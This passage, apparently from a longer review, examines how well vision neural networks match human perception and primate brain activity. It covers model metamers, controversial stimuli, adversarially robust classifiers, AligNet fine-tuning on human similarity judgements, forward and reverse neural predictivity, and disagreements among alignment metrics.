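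The benefit does not seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers was 0.31, not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal signals, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate layers.

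A network can pass this test without being a good model of human vision. A program that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but could not recognise objects. Failing is more informative because it means some images are equivalent to a dog photograph for the network but unrecognisable to people.

### Insensitivities peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, people's success at recognising a layer's metamers correlated strongly with that of other networks.

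The networks failed to recognise one another's metamers. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that the others detect, and that learning to classify photographs does not require ignoring them. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these insensitivities.

This is compatible with the earlier findings that CNNs make similar errors to one another and that adversarial examples often fool several networks. Training pushes networks towards the same predictive patterns but puts much less constraint on their responses to images unlike any photograph. Feather and colleagues point out that many different functions fit the same training data. Two networks may therefore agree on silhouettes and still respond differently to an image tailored to one of them.

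If each network is insensitive to different things, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because some networks will respond to differences that others ignore. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this with small groups of networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They report that other networks recognised about 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The method worked well for CNNs but less well for transformers. The study measured recognition by other networks, not people, so it is only indirect evidence that people would find the images easier to recognise.

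Networks do share some insensitivities. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 image networks to brain scans to predict responses in two visual areas. They made metamers that preserved the predictions of a family of related networks. They measured error on a scale where 0 means the predicted responses are identical and 1 is the average squared difference between the responses predicted for two unrelated photographs. The mean error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. The error was bound to be lower within the family because the search targeted those networks, but an error of 0.41 means the metamers also preserved part of the other families' predictions.

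People might have individual insensitivities too. An image that matched a dog photograph in one person's visual system might look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can check this, because finding such an image requires access to all the activations in that person's visual system. Feather and colleagues argue that these insensitivities are not inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. Their argument is fair for recognition systems in general, but it does not establish that human vision lacks them.

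### Images that set two models against each other

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed a method for comparing models directly. The method uses *controversial stimuli*, which are images that two models classify differently, each with confidence. A person's answer cannot match both models, so every such image is evidence against at least one of them.

Ordinary test images provide little evidence of this kind. If two models each recognise 99% of handwritten digits, they can disagree on at most 2% of them. The more accurate model may also be less humanlike. For example, Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces cameras leave in images, which works because pet owners tend to use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment.

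The same difficulty arises in hearing research. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially robust models make nearly identical predictions of brain responses to natural sounds.

To create an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, Golan and colleagues used this score:

controversiality = the smallest of A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3) and 1 − B(7)

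Here A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7, and so on. The models could detect several digits in one image, or none, so the score also requires each model to reject the other's digit. If A(7) is 0.95, A(3) is 0.10, B(3) is 0.90 and B(7) is 0.20, the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.80. A program started with noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score. Images had to score at least 0.75.

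Unlike an adversarial attack, this search needs no correct label and no limit on the change, because people judge the finished images.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 720 controversial images and 100 images of ordinary digits. The researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. The second experiment compared 60 people with seven models trained on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10.

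Images synthesised to make two standard discriminative classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both as models of human perception. When a discriminative digit classifier was paired with a generative one instead, the image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected.

A generative model best predicted human ratings of digits, and a model with both discriminative and generative training best predicted ratings of CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained models came second on CIFAR-10. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

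The models' rankings depended on which images were tested. The discriminative models predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than the generative ones did. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the partly generative model was not significantly better than the adversarially trained ones, so its overall lead over them depended on the ordinary photographs.

In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte concludes that generative computations play an important role in human recognition. The experiments cannot establish this, because the competing models differed in more than their training objectives. The researchers did rule out some alternative explanations, such as the winning digit model's use of a separate network for each digit. Chang Ortega and colleagues later found that partly generative training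 made otherwise identical networks more humanlike. Their result strengthens the case for such training but does not show that the brain works the same way.

### Robust models against one another

Adversarially trained models have more recognisable metamers than standard ones, and they did fairly well against standard models in Golan and colleagues' experiments. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) set robust models against each other to test whether they also divide images into categories much as people do.

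When Golan and colleagues had tried this, the images were often unrecognisable. Such images are a poor test of where a model draws the line between two categories, because a classifier learns to distinguish lions from frogs but not lions from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which gave every picture an object-like form. They made the pictures as follows:

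1. They chose two models and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. A search program proposed 22 settings for the generator. Each setting had 128 numbers that controlled the picture's appearance and two that controlled the mix of the chosen classes.
3. The generator produced the 22 pictures, and both models calculated probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories.
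4. The program favoured pictures with a high value of log p₁(lion) + log p₂(race car), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. It then proposed new settings closer to the successful ones, for up to 500 rounds.

The four models were two CNNs, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. All had been trained to resist changes of up to 4 brightness levels. They formed six pairs, and each pair could be assigned two of the eight classes, such as golden retriever and garbage truck, in 56 ways. For each combination, the researchers kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in total.

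Sixty people in the United States judged the pictures online with no time limit. Each person saw 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two target classes, which appeared as labels beside the picture, and indicated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

The table gives the percentage of individual human choices that each predictor matched. "Targeted" pictures are those the search created using the model in question.

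| Predictor | Pictures | Human choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Targeted | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Targeted | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Targeted | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Targeted | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Targeted | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four models | Made with the other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All | 85.9% |

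None of the four targeted models predicted people's choices better than chance, which is 50%. They did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, where they matched 45.3% to 54.5% of choices. When people were certain of their answers, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6%, while the majority of other people matched about 93%.

A more sensitive measure took account of people's confidence and the strength of each model's preference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two CNNs scored 0.10 and 0.15, a weak but statistically significant correspondence. The transformers' scores were not significantly above zero.

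Each picture targets two models that disagree about it, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. The average across the four models must therefore be 50%, whatever the models are like. The experiment could show only whether some models matched more choices than others, and they did not. People rejected each model's preferred label on about half of the choices, so all four models have many clear disagreements with people. But the figures near 50% do not estimate how often the models would agree with people on other images.

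The results for the 17 untargeted models, which came from RobustBench, do not have this constraint because Reznik and colleagues did not use those models to create or select any pictures. On average, these models matched 67.3% of individual human choices, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these models agreed on 67.2% of pictures, so they differed from one another about as much as they differed from people.

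Among the 17 models, those with higher accuracy under attack were not reliably closer to people. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. A strong one seems unlikely, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images very close to its training photographs and gives no direct guidance about a picture halfway between a lion and a race car.

### Whether optimised images are a fair test

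One objection is that nobody encounters such images outside an experiment, so a model should not have to classify them as people do. For any model, a determined search might find images that it classifies differently from people.

Reznik and colleagues tested this second worry with a simulation. They replaced the human answers with choices generated from one model's probabilities, adding enough variability to imitate real disagreement between people, and scored all four models on the original pictures. The model used to generate the choices matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them, even on pictures that targeted it. The other three would have averaged about 38%, since the four-model average had to be 50%. The search therefore does not force every model it targets to score badly, and if one of the four had shared people's category boundaries, it would have stood out clearly.

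The comparison with people is still uneven, because the search had access to the models' outputs but not to anyone's visual system. Each of the four models matched about 50% of human choices when the search targeted it, but 64.6% to 72.0% when the search targeted other models. A large part of their disagreement with people was therefore specific to the targeted model, much as metamers depend on the peculiarities of one network.

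The fairest comparison is between the 17 untargeted models and individual people, because the search targeted neither, so direct targeting cannot explain the gap of 14 percentage points between them. That gap may still be larger than it would be on randomly generated pictures, because the search selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 models are classifiers of the same broad kind.

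These images do not show how often such disagreements occur in ordinary use. For someone sorting holiday photographs, they may be too rare to matter. They matter more when software adjusts an image or sound until a model gives the desired response, because that is also a search and can find a result that works on the model but not on people. Feather and colleagues expect models to be harder to use for enhancing signals if they are insensitive to changes that people notice. Even rare images can refute the claim that a model categorises images as people do, provided that people agree about what those images show.

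Reznik and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers with one kind of robustness, and it is unknown whether generative classifiers of that scale would do better. Their search needs only a model's output probabilities, so researchers could also apply it to commercial systems that provide them.

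## Comparing internal representations with human judgements and brain activity

Synthesised images can show that a model's category boundaries differ from people's, but not how the model arranges things within and between categories. A network can sort dogs, cats and trucks correctly even if it represents dogs as more like trucks than like cats. Researchers therefore also compare models' representations with human judgements or brain recordings. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model's representations order and group things as those judgements or brain responses do.

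### Odd-one-out choices

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair, so a model can do the task without naming what the pictures show. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and researchers calculate how similar each pair of lists is. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) multiply the numbers that share a position in the two lists and add up the products. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the model's odd one out.

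Suppose a tiny network represents each picture by two numbers, one for greenness and one for signs of an animal's face. A lizard gets (3, 1), a leaf (3, 0) and a dog (0, 2).

lizard and leaf: 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9

lizard and dog: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2

leaf and dog: 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

The network picks the dog, but most people would pick the leaf. Its score is the share of triplets on which it makes the human choice, and guessing gives 33.3%.

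The score doesn't reflect how close the decision was, so similarities of 9 and 8.9 count the same as 9 and 2. It also doesn't reflect the reason for a choice, so a network that paired the lizard with the dog because both stood on sand would get full credit. The score also depends on which triplets are used, since almost any network can separate two dogs from a truck.

People often disagree about which picture is the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimate that this disagreement limits accuracy to 66.7% on THINGS, a collection of human choices about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

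### Correlating similarity matrices

Another method compares all the pairs at once. Researchers make a table of how similar people find every pair of things, make a second table from the model's representations, and correlate the two. This is *representational similarity analysis*. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs from most to least similar. Four things make six pairs:

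| Pair | People's rank | Network's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and trout | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog and trout | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog and truck | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and truck | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Trout and truck | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With n pairs and no ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. That looks reasonably good, even though the network represents a dog as more like a truck than like a trout. The correlation summarises the whole table in one number, so it does not show which relations are wrong.

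Using ranks also discards the size of the similarities. The method does not depend on which unit carries which information, because shuffling a network's units leaves every similarity unchanged. This is useful when the other table comes from human ratings or a brain scan, which have no units that correspond to the network's.

### AligNet: teaching models human similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer trained on labelled images, represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They argue that vision models capture the similarities among close relatives, such as breeds of dog, much better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. Ordinary training on labels does little to teach a network the broad relations, because it penalises mistaking a lizard for a leaf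 as much as mistaking a lizard for a dog.

A 2023 comparison of pretrained networks, also led by Muttenthaler, found that training images and objective affected agreement with human similarity judgements far more than model size or design did. The later figures fit this finding. On triplets from broadly different categories, ViT-B trained with labels matched people 36.1% of the time, barely above chance, while DINOv2, a model of the same size trained without labels, matched them 57.4% of the time.

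AligNet, which *Nature* published in 2025, is a method for adding the missing structure to a finished model. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the method uses a second model to imitate them:

1. The researchers fitted a *teacher* to the human choices in THINGS. They took a large vision-language model, SigLIP-So400m, left it unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its representations. In the tiny network above, such a transformation might divide greenness by 3 and multiply the face number by 4. The lizard becomes (1, 4), the leaf (1, 0) and the dog (0, 8). The lizard's similarity is then 1 to the leaf and 32 to the dog, so the leaf is the odd one out.
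2. They applied the teacher to the ImageNet training photographs and sorted these into broad clusters. Each new triplet contained two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher judged the triplets. It gave a probability for each of the three possible answers, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because the researchers had also fitted it to how uncertain people were.
4. They fine-tuned other pretrained models, the *students*, to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty discouraged large changes to a student's existing numbers, to preserve the fine distinctions that it had already learned.

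The teacher matched 61.7% of the human choices in the THINGS test data, fairly close to the limit of 66.7%. To test the students at different levels of abstraction, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table gives the range across models.

| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
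| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The broad categories improved most, as the researchers had predicted. The fine distinctions improved less, and DINOv1, the model that started highest there, has the same 62.9% before and after. At category boundaries, most models had little room for improvement. (The paper credits the model ViT-L with a small gain there, although its listed accuracy falls from 93.7% to 93.2%.)

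Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) highlights a relative improvement of up to 93.5% in the broad judgements, a figure that is so large partly because the worst models started near chance. A student model that scores above the level of human agreement is not therefore more humanlike than people, because, as with κ, an observer without individual lapses can agree with people better than they agree with one another.

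Response times are more persuasive evidence, because the students never learned from them. People take longer over triplets they find difficult. The researchers calculated each model's uncertainty from how close in value the three similarities were, and correlated it with the response times. For the broad categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

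Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better vision models that had not been fine-tuned, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the students. Both Gemini models are now old, so this result is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

### Effects on learning from few examples and on unfamiliar images

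The fine-tuned models also did better at ordinary classification tasks. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. DINOv2's accuracy on pictures of pets rose to 2.7 times its original level. Every type of model improved on the BREEDS benchmarks, which test unfamiliar subgroups, such as breeds of dog that were not among those used to teach the model "dog". On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

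Better representation of broad categories may well explain these gains. A model that groups lizards with other animals needs fewer examples to learn the category "animal". But the Max Planck Society's phrase "consistent performance increases" is too strong, because eight of the 40 one-example tests did not improve.

The main experiments leave most of the earlier questions about human and machine perception open. They do not test whether the fine-tuned models fail on the same images as people, name the shape in cue-conflict images, withstand adversarial changes or have metamers that people can recognise. Testing on ImageNet-A cannot replace an adversarial attack, because its photographs were not optimised to fool the model under test.

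Muttenthaler and colleagues name further limits. Their models don't account for context, but people may judge a dog to be closer to a cat than to a wolf if they have pets in mind. Their approach also treats human judgement as uniform, although it may vary between individuals and cultures. Finally, they doubt that a technical system should always match human judgement perfectly, since that judgement contains flaws and contradictions.

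### Predicting neurons from model units

The third procedure uses brain recordings, mostly from the *inferior temporal (IT) cortex* of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Electrodes record how strongly neurons respond to each picture, and researchers try to predict those responses from a network's activations for the same pictures.

Suppose a network has two units and an electrode records one neuron. For a picture of a dog, the units have activations of 1 and 3 and the neuron fires 5 times. For a truck, the activations are 2 and 0 and the neuron fires 4 times. These two pictures fix the weights:

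predicted response = 2 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2

The researchers then test the formula on new pictures.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bear | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean response)

Each prediction is off by 2, so the squared errors add up to 12. The mean response is 6, and the squared differences from it are 16, 4 and 4, which add up to 24. The explained variance is 1 − 12/24, or 50%.

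Parts of the network that the formula does not use have no effect on this score. If the network had a thousand more units that responded to patterns no neuron registers, the fitting procedure could give them all a weight of zero and the score would still be 50%. The weights can also make up for large differences in emphasis, for instance by making a faint signal in the network the main predictor of a neuron's activity.

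The choice of test images also limits these comparisons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a study of 38 networks, points out that researchers usually fit and test the formula on one kind of image, such as photographs of natural objects, although a true model of a neuron would have to predict its response to any image. Images designed to test models, such as controversial stimuli, can be more demanding. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed when researchers used them to synthesise images meant to control how strongly a monkey's neurons fired.

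Monkeys are also an imperfect substitute for people. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), an early comparison of networks with macaque cortex, lists several unresolved issues, including viewing time, the animals' task and how recordings are converted into numbers. For comparisons with the human brain, it suggests first equating the performance of macaques and people, then using the monkey recordings as a proxy. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, describes a more basic difference. Monkeys can extend many categories, such as animate and inanimate, to new pictures, but they fail on categories that culture defines, and they behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. A network could therefore match monkey cortex well and still lack distinctions that human similarity judgements depend on.

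### Predicting model units from neurons

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto also ran the prediction in the opposite direction, using responses in macaque IT cortex to predict the activations of each unit in a network. In the example above, this would reveal the thousand extra units, because no combination of neural responses could reproduce their activations.

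The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), it used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds, plus 300 pictures of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier presentation of the work, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and object judgements from 80 people.

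Muzellec and Kar found that networks that explained about half the variance in IT cortex often contained units that they could not predict from IT activity. They saw this imbalance in a vision transformer and three CNNs, but not when they predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's. They call the units they can predict from IT activity "common" and the others "unique".

The common units also matter more for behaviour. In the 2025 version, the tenth of units that best matched the neurons were more accurate than the worst-matching tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. This held for different categories of object, which suggests that the division reflects something real about the networks and is not just a by-product of the statistics.

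The recordings leave it uncertain how much of a network has no counterpart in the brain. IT cortex contains far more neurons than 288 sites can sample, so a unit that looks unique to the network might correspond to neurons that no electrode reached. The comparison between monkeys only partly resolves this. It shows that the recordings are good enough to predict another monkey's neurons, but two similar samples of the same brain area would probably predict each other about equally well even if both missed many of its neurons.

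In York's announcement, Kar says that models which fail in the reverse direction "don't really serve as good hypotheses for the brain". The results support a narrower conclusion. A network is a poor hypothesis as a whole if many of its units have no counterpart in IT cortex, but the units that do have counterparts may still describe part of what IT cortex does.

The unique units may be related to adversarial examples. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reports Muzellec and Kar's finding that adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from cortical activity. He suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that the brain does not use, which would fit the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn faint but predictive patterns.

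### Language models that predict visual cortex

Even a model that doesn't process images can get a good prediction score. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 photographs for which they had brain scans from four people and electrode recordings from six macaques. They gave the photographs to 13 vision models and 10 vision-language models. They gave another 16 models, trained only on text, five captions in place of each photograph. The table shows the average prediction scores, where higher is better.

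| Brain area | Vision models | Vision-language models | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaques, IT cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| People, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, primary visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The text-only models scored about nine tenths as high as the vision models in human high-level visual cortex. They did much worse in the early visual areas, where neurons respond to details that captions leave out, such as edges. The language models therefore cannot simply be flexible enough to fit anything.

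AlphaGalileo (2025) reports a related result from Adrien Doerig and colleagues, who also used language models to predict human brain responses to images. Conwell and colleagues object to taking such findings as a sign that language shapes human vision, as some researchers had, because the same models also predict cortical responses in macaques, which have no language. Of the variance their predictors explained in human high-level cortex, 67% was shared by monkey cortex and at least one of the models. They think it more likely that language reflects the structure of the visual world, so learning from either produces partly similar representations.

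The captions do give the text-only models an advantage, because the people who wrote them had already recognised what was in the photographs and picked out what mattered. Even so, a high score in these areas mainly shows that a model represents what is in the picture, and is only weak evidence that the model extracts this information as the brain does.

A 2026 preprint whose title begins *Shared texture-like representations, not global form* attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture-like features that both represent. If that is right, a network could predict brain activity well and still be insensitive to how an object's parts are arranged.

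### An illusion in monkey cortex but not in the networks

Most of these comparisons use still pictures, shown one at a time. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) tested whether representations also depend on what was shown before. It used the *motion aftereffect*. After a person watches stripes drift to the right, a stationary object seems to lie slightly too far to the left. The object and its image on the retina have not moved, so the shift must come from the visual system.

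Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with 3-second top-ups, then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Stripes drifting right shifted their answers 0.20 degrees of visual angle left, and stripes drifting left shifted them 0.13 degrees right, a difference of 0.33 degrees.

For the monkeys, the researchers fitted a formula that estimates an object's position from the activity of IT neurons. They fitted it to responses recorded without drifting stripes, then applied it to responses recorded after the stripes. The estimated positions for the two directions of motion differed by 0.84 degrees, in the same direction as in people. The shift after rightward motion was statistically significant, but the 0.14-degree shift after leftward motion could be due to chance. The sizes of the human and monkey effects are not comparable, because the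 monkeys watched the stripes for only 3 seconds and did not report where they saw the objects.

An ordinary image network cannot pass this test because it has no memory, so the same picture always produces the same activations. The researchers therefore gave five such networks a simple form of fatigue, in which units respond less the longer a stimulus lasts, at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. They also tested two networks that process sequences of images.

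| Observer | Difference between the two directions of motion |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with added fatigue | Less than 0.002° |
| SlowFast (video network) | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN (network with feedback) | About 0° |

Fatigue alone therefore does not produce the illusion, and neither do these two ways of processing sequences. The researchers created a shift by taking the change that stripes caused in the monkeys' neural responses and imposing it on a network's activations, so the network's representation can hold such an effect, but the effect came from the monkey data.

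The study appeared in *Current Biology*, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). The experiment did not include large multimodal models, and all seven networks it tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, though the article describes them as state-of-the-art. Whether the missing illusion is a fault also depends on the network's purpose. VGG-16, one of the CNNs, encoded objects' true horizontal position more accurately than the recorded neurons did, with a correlation of 0.84 against about 0.6. A robot arm should probably reach for the true position, while a model of human vision should reproduce the error.

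Newer types of network come closer to the brain in how they handle motion. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared image and video networks with human perception and macaque IT cortex. When Kar disrupted the appearance of moving objects but preserved their motion, human perception and IT responses were robust to the change, while most video recognition models were not. Predictive world models, which learn to predict what happens next, were also robust and matched IT cortex best. But no model reproduced the shift in the cortex from early responses that depended mainly on appearance to later ones that tracked motion regardless of what the object looked like.

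Learning can change a network and a brain in similar ways. York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain research finds* (2026) reports that Kar, Lynn Sörensen and James DiCarlo trained monkeys and a network with a brain-like design to identify the same objects. As the network improved, its representations reorganised much as those in the monkeys' brains did.

### Whether capable models converge on one representation

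In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representation. They suggested that the brain's visual representations might be another instance of that representation. As Mineault explains the intuition, a sufficiently dense sample of reality is compatible with only one geometry. A network trained on few or unrepresentative images would have its own flaws, but better data should remove them. If the hypothesis held exactly for the brain, neuroscientists could wait for AI models to improve and then study the models.

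Text-only models can predict activity in visual cortex, which is evidence of some convergence because vision and language models learn from such different material. Researchers have also matched the representations of text models with those of image models without using any paired captions and images. In a 2025 study that Mineault cites, Chen and Bonner found a small number of dimensions that networks of different designs share with one another and with brains. Conwell and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for part of the overlap between vision and language models: their internet training data also overlap.

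Other evidence suggests that networks are not converging on the brain. Mineault points out that they explain only about half the variance of neurons in high-level visual cortex, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. A 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre found that networks with more than about 70% accuracy on their recognition benchmark explain less of the neural variance than less accurate ones. In the same year, Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data kept improving the match with human behaviour while the match with neurons levelled off. This levelling off is hard to explain if, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, the problem is that the data are still not varied enough.

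Networks can also differ from one another in their internal representations. Before fine-tuning, models in the AligNet study with different training objectives had dissimilar representations, and those trained on labels differed most from the others. Their representations became much more alike only after fine-tuning on the same simulated human judgements.

Mineault reconciles the shared dimensions with the results of Muzellec and Kar by pointing to how the methods weight dimensions. Suppose a network has 10 dimensions that it shares with the brain, each with a variance of 9, and 100 dimensions of its own, each with a variance of 0.1. The shared dimensions make up 90% of the total variance, so a comparison that weights dimensions by variance would find close agreement, even though 100 of the network's 110 dimensions have no counterpart in the brain. Similarity matrices mostly reflect the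 high-variance dimensions, whereas reverse prediction can also detect the low-variance ones.

The small dimensions may matter, since an adversarial attack needs only a faint pattern to change a network's answer. Work on the visual cortex of mice and macaques suggests that brains limit the variance of such dimensions. If one ranks the dimensions of the neural response by variance, the tenth has about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. Stringer and colleagues, who reported this pattern in mice in 2019, argued that a slower decline would let tiny changes in an image alter the response abruptly, while a faster one would leave the brain less able to represent detail.

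There is therefore good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that capable vision systems share a core of large dimensions, but not for the strong version, that better models will come to represent images as the brain does. Mineault treats convergence as the default and wants neuroscientists to study where brains and networks diverge. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work.

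## What the evidence says about trusting representations called aligned

Suppose a recycling plant installs a camera and a vision model to pick batteries out of household waste, because crushed batteries can start fires. The supplier calls the model's representations "aligned with human perception", and the plant's manager reasons like this:

1. The model finds batteries in test photographs as accurately as trained workers do.
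2. Its representations match human judgements or brain recordings on some measure.
3. A match on the tested images carries over to images that nobody has tested.
4. The plant can therefore rely on the model's concept of a battery as it would on a worker's.

Equal accuracy is the easiest of these claims to establish, but it is the weakest support for the conclusion, because a model can match a worker's score while making different errors and using different cues. The argument depends mainly on what the measured match means and how far it generalizes.

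### Whether the measures agree

Different measures of alignment can rank the same models differently, so it matters which one the supplier used. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared rankings from Brain-Score, model-vs-human, odd-one-out tasks and attention maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that an observer relies on. For the 80 models with scores on all 69 Brain-Score measures considered, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Some brain measures correlated negatively with behavioural ones.

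Measures based on the same images tended to agree. But among 42 models, odd-one-out scores correlated more strongly with measures of the primary visual cortex (V1), an early area that responds to edges, than with other behavioural measures or measures of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This is surprising, because choosing the odd one out seems to depend on what the objects are. Attention-map scores had no significant correlation with any other measure.

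Ahlert and colleagues suggest that alignment has many dimensions and that each method captures a different one. They say this assumes the measures are sound, which is doubtful for some. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brain-Score's two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42. One small network scored 0.783 on the first, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing it below 110th.

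Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly with anything. If repeating a typical measure gave results that correlated with the first set at only 0.42, as those two V1 benchmarks do with each other, the standard correction for noise would raise the average correlation from 0.198 to about 0.47. The measures would then have more in common than they seem to, but any single score would be a less reliable guide to the model.

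Averaging scores can also let one measure dominate a ranking. Brain-Score's overall figure is the mean of a brain score and a behavioural score. Because the behavioural scores vary more, they explained 95% of the variance in the overall figure, while the brain scores explained 33%. The top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain measures. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the old one. They describe the changes as arguably not "dramatic", but they seem larger than that description suggests.

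*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also found that different measures gave different results for which networks were closest to recordings from monkeys. What counted as a good score depended on both the measure and the dataset, so an alignment score of 0.8 means little by itself.

Xu and colleagues' 2024 study of error measures found that machines that behave alike under a broad set of conditions usually have similar representations. This finding is less helpful for comparing machines with people, because networks share training methods and often training images, so their similar behaviour is more likely to have a similar cause.

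*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends combining complementary measures. The useful measures for the plant would be those closest to the job, such as whether the model and the workers miss the same batteries.

### High scores from the wrong features

Bowers and colleagues borrow an analogy from Guest and Martin. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two have entirely different mechanisms. A network could likewise predict human judgements or brain activity without working like a brain.

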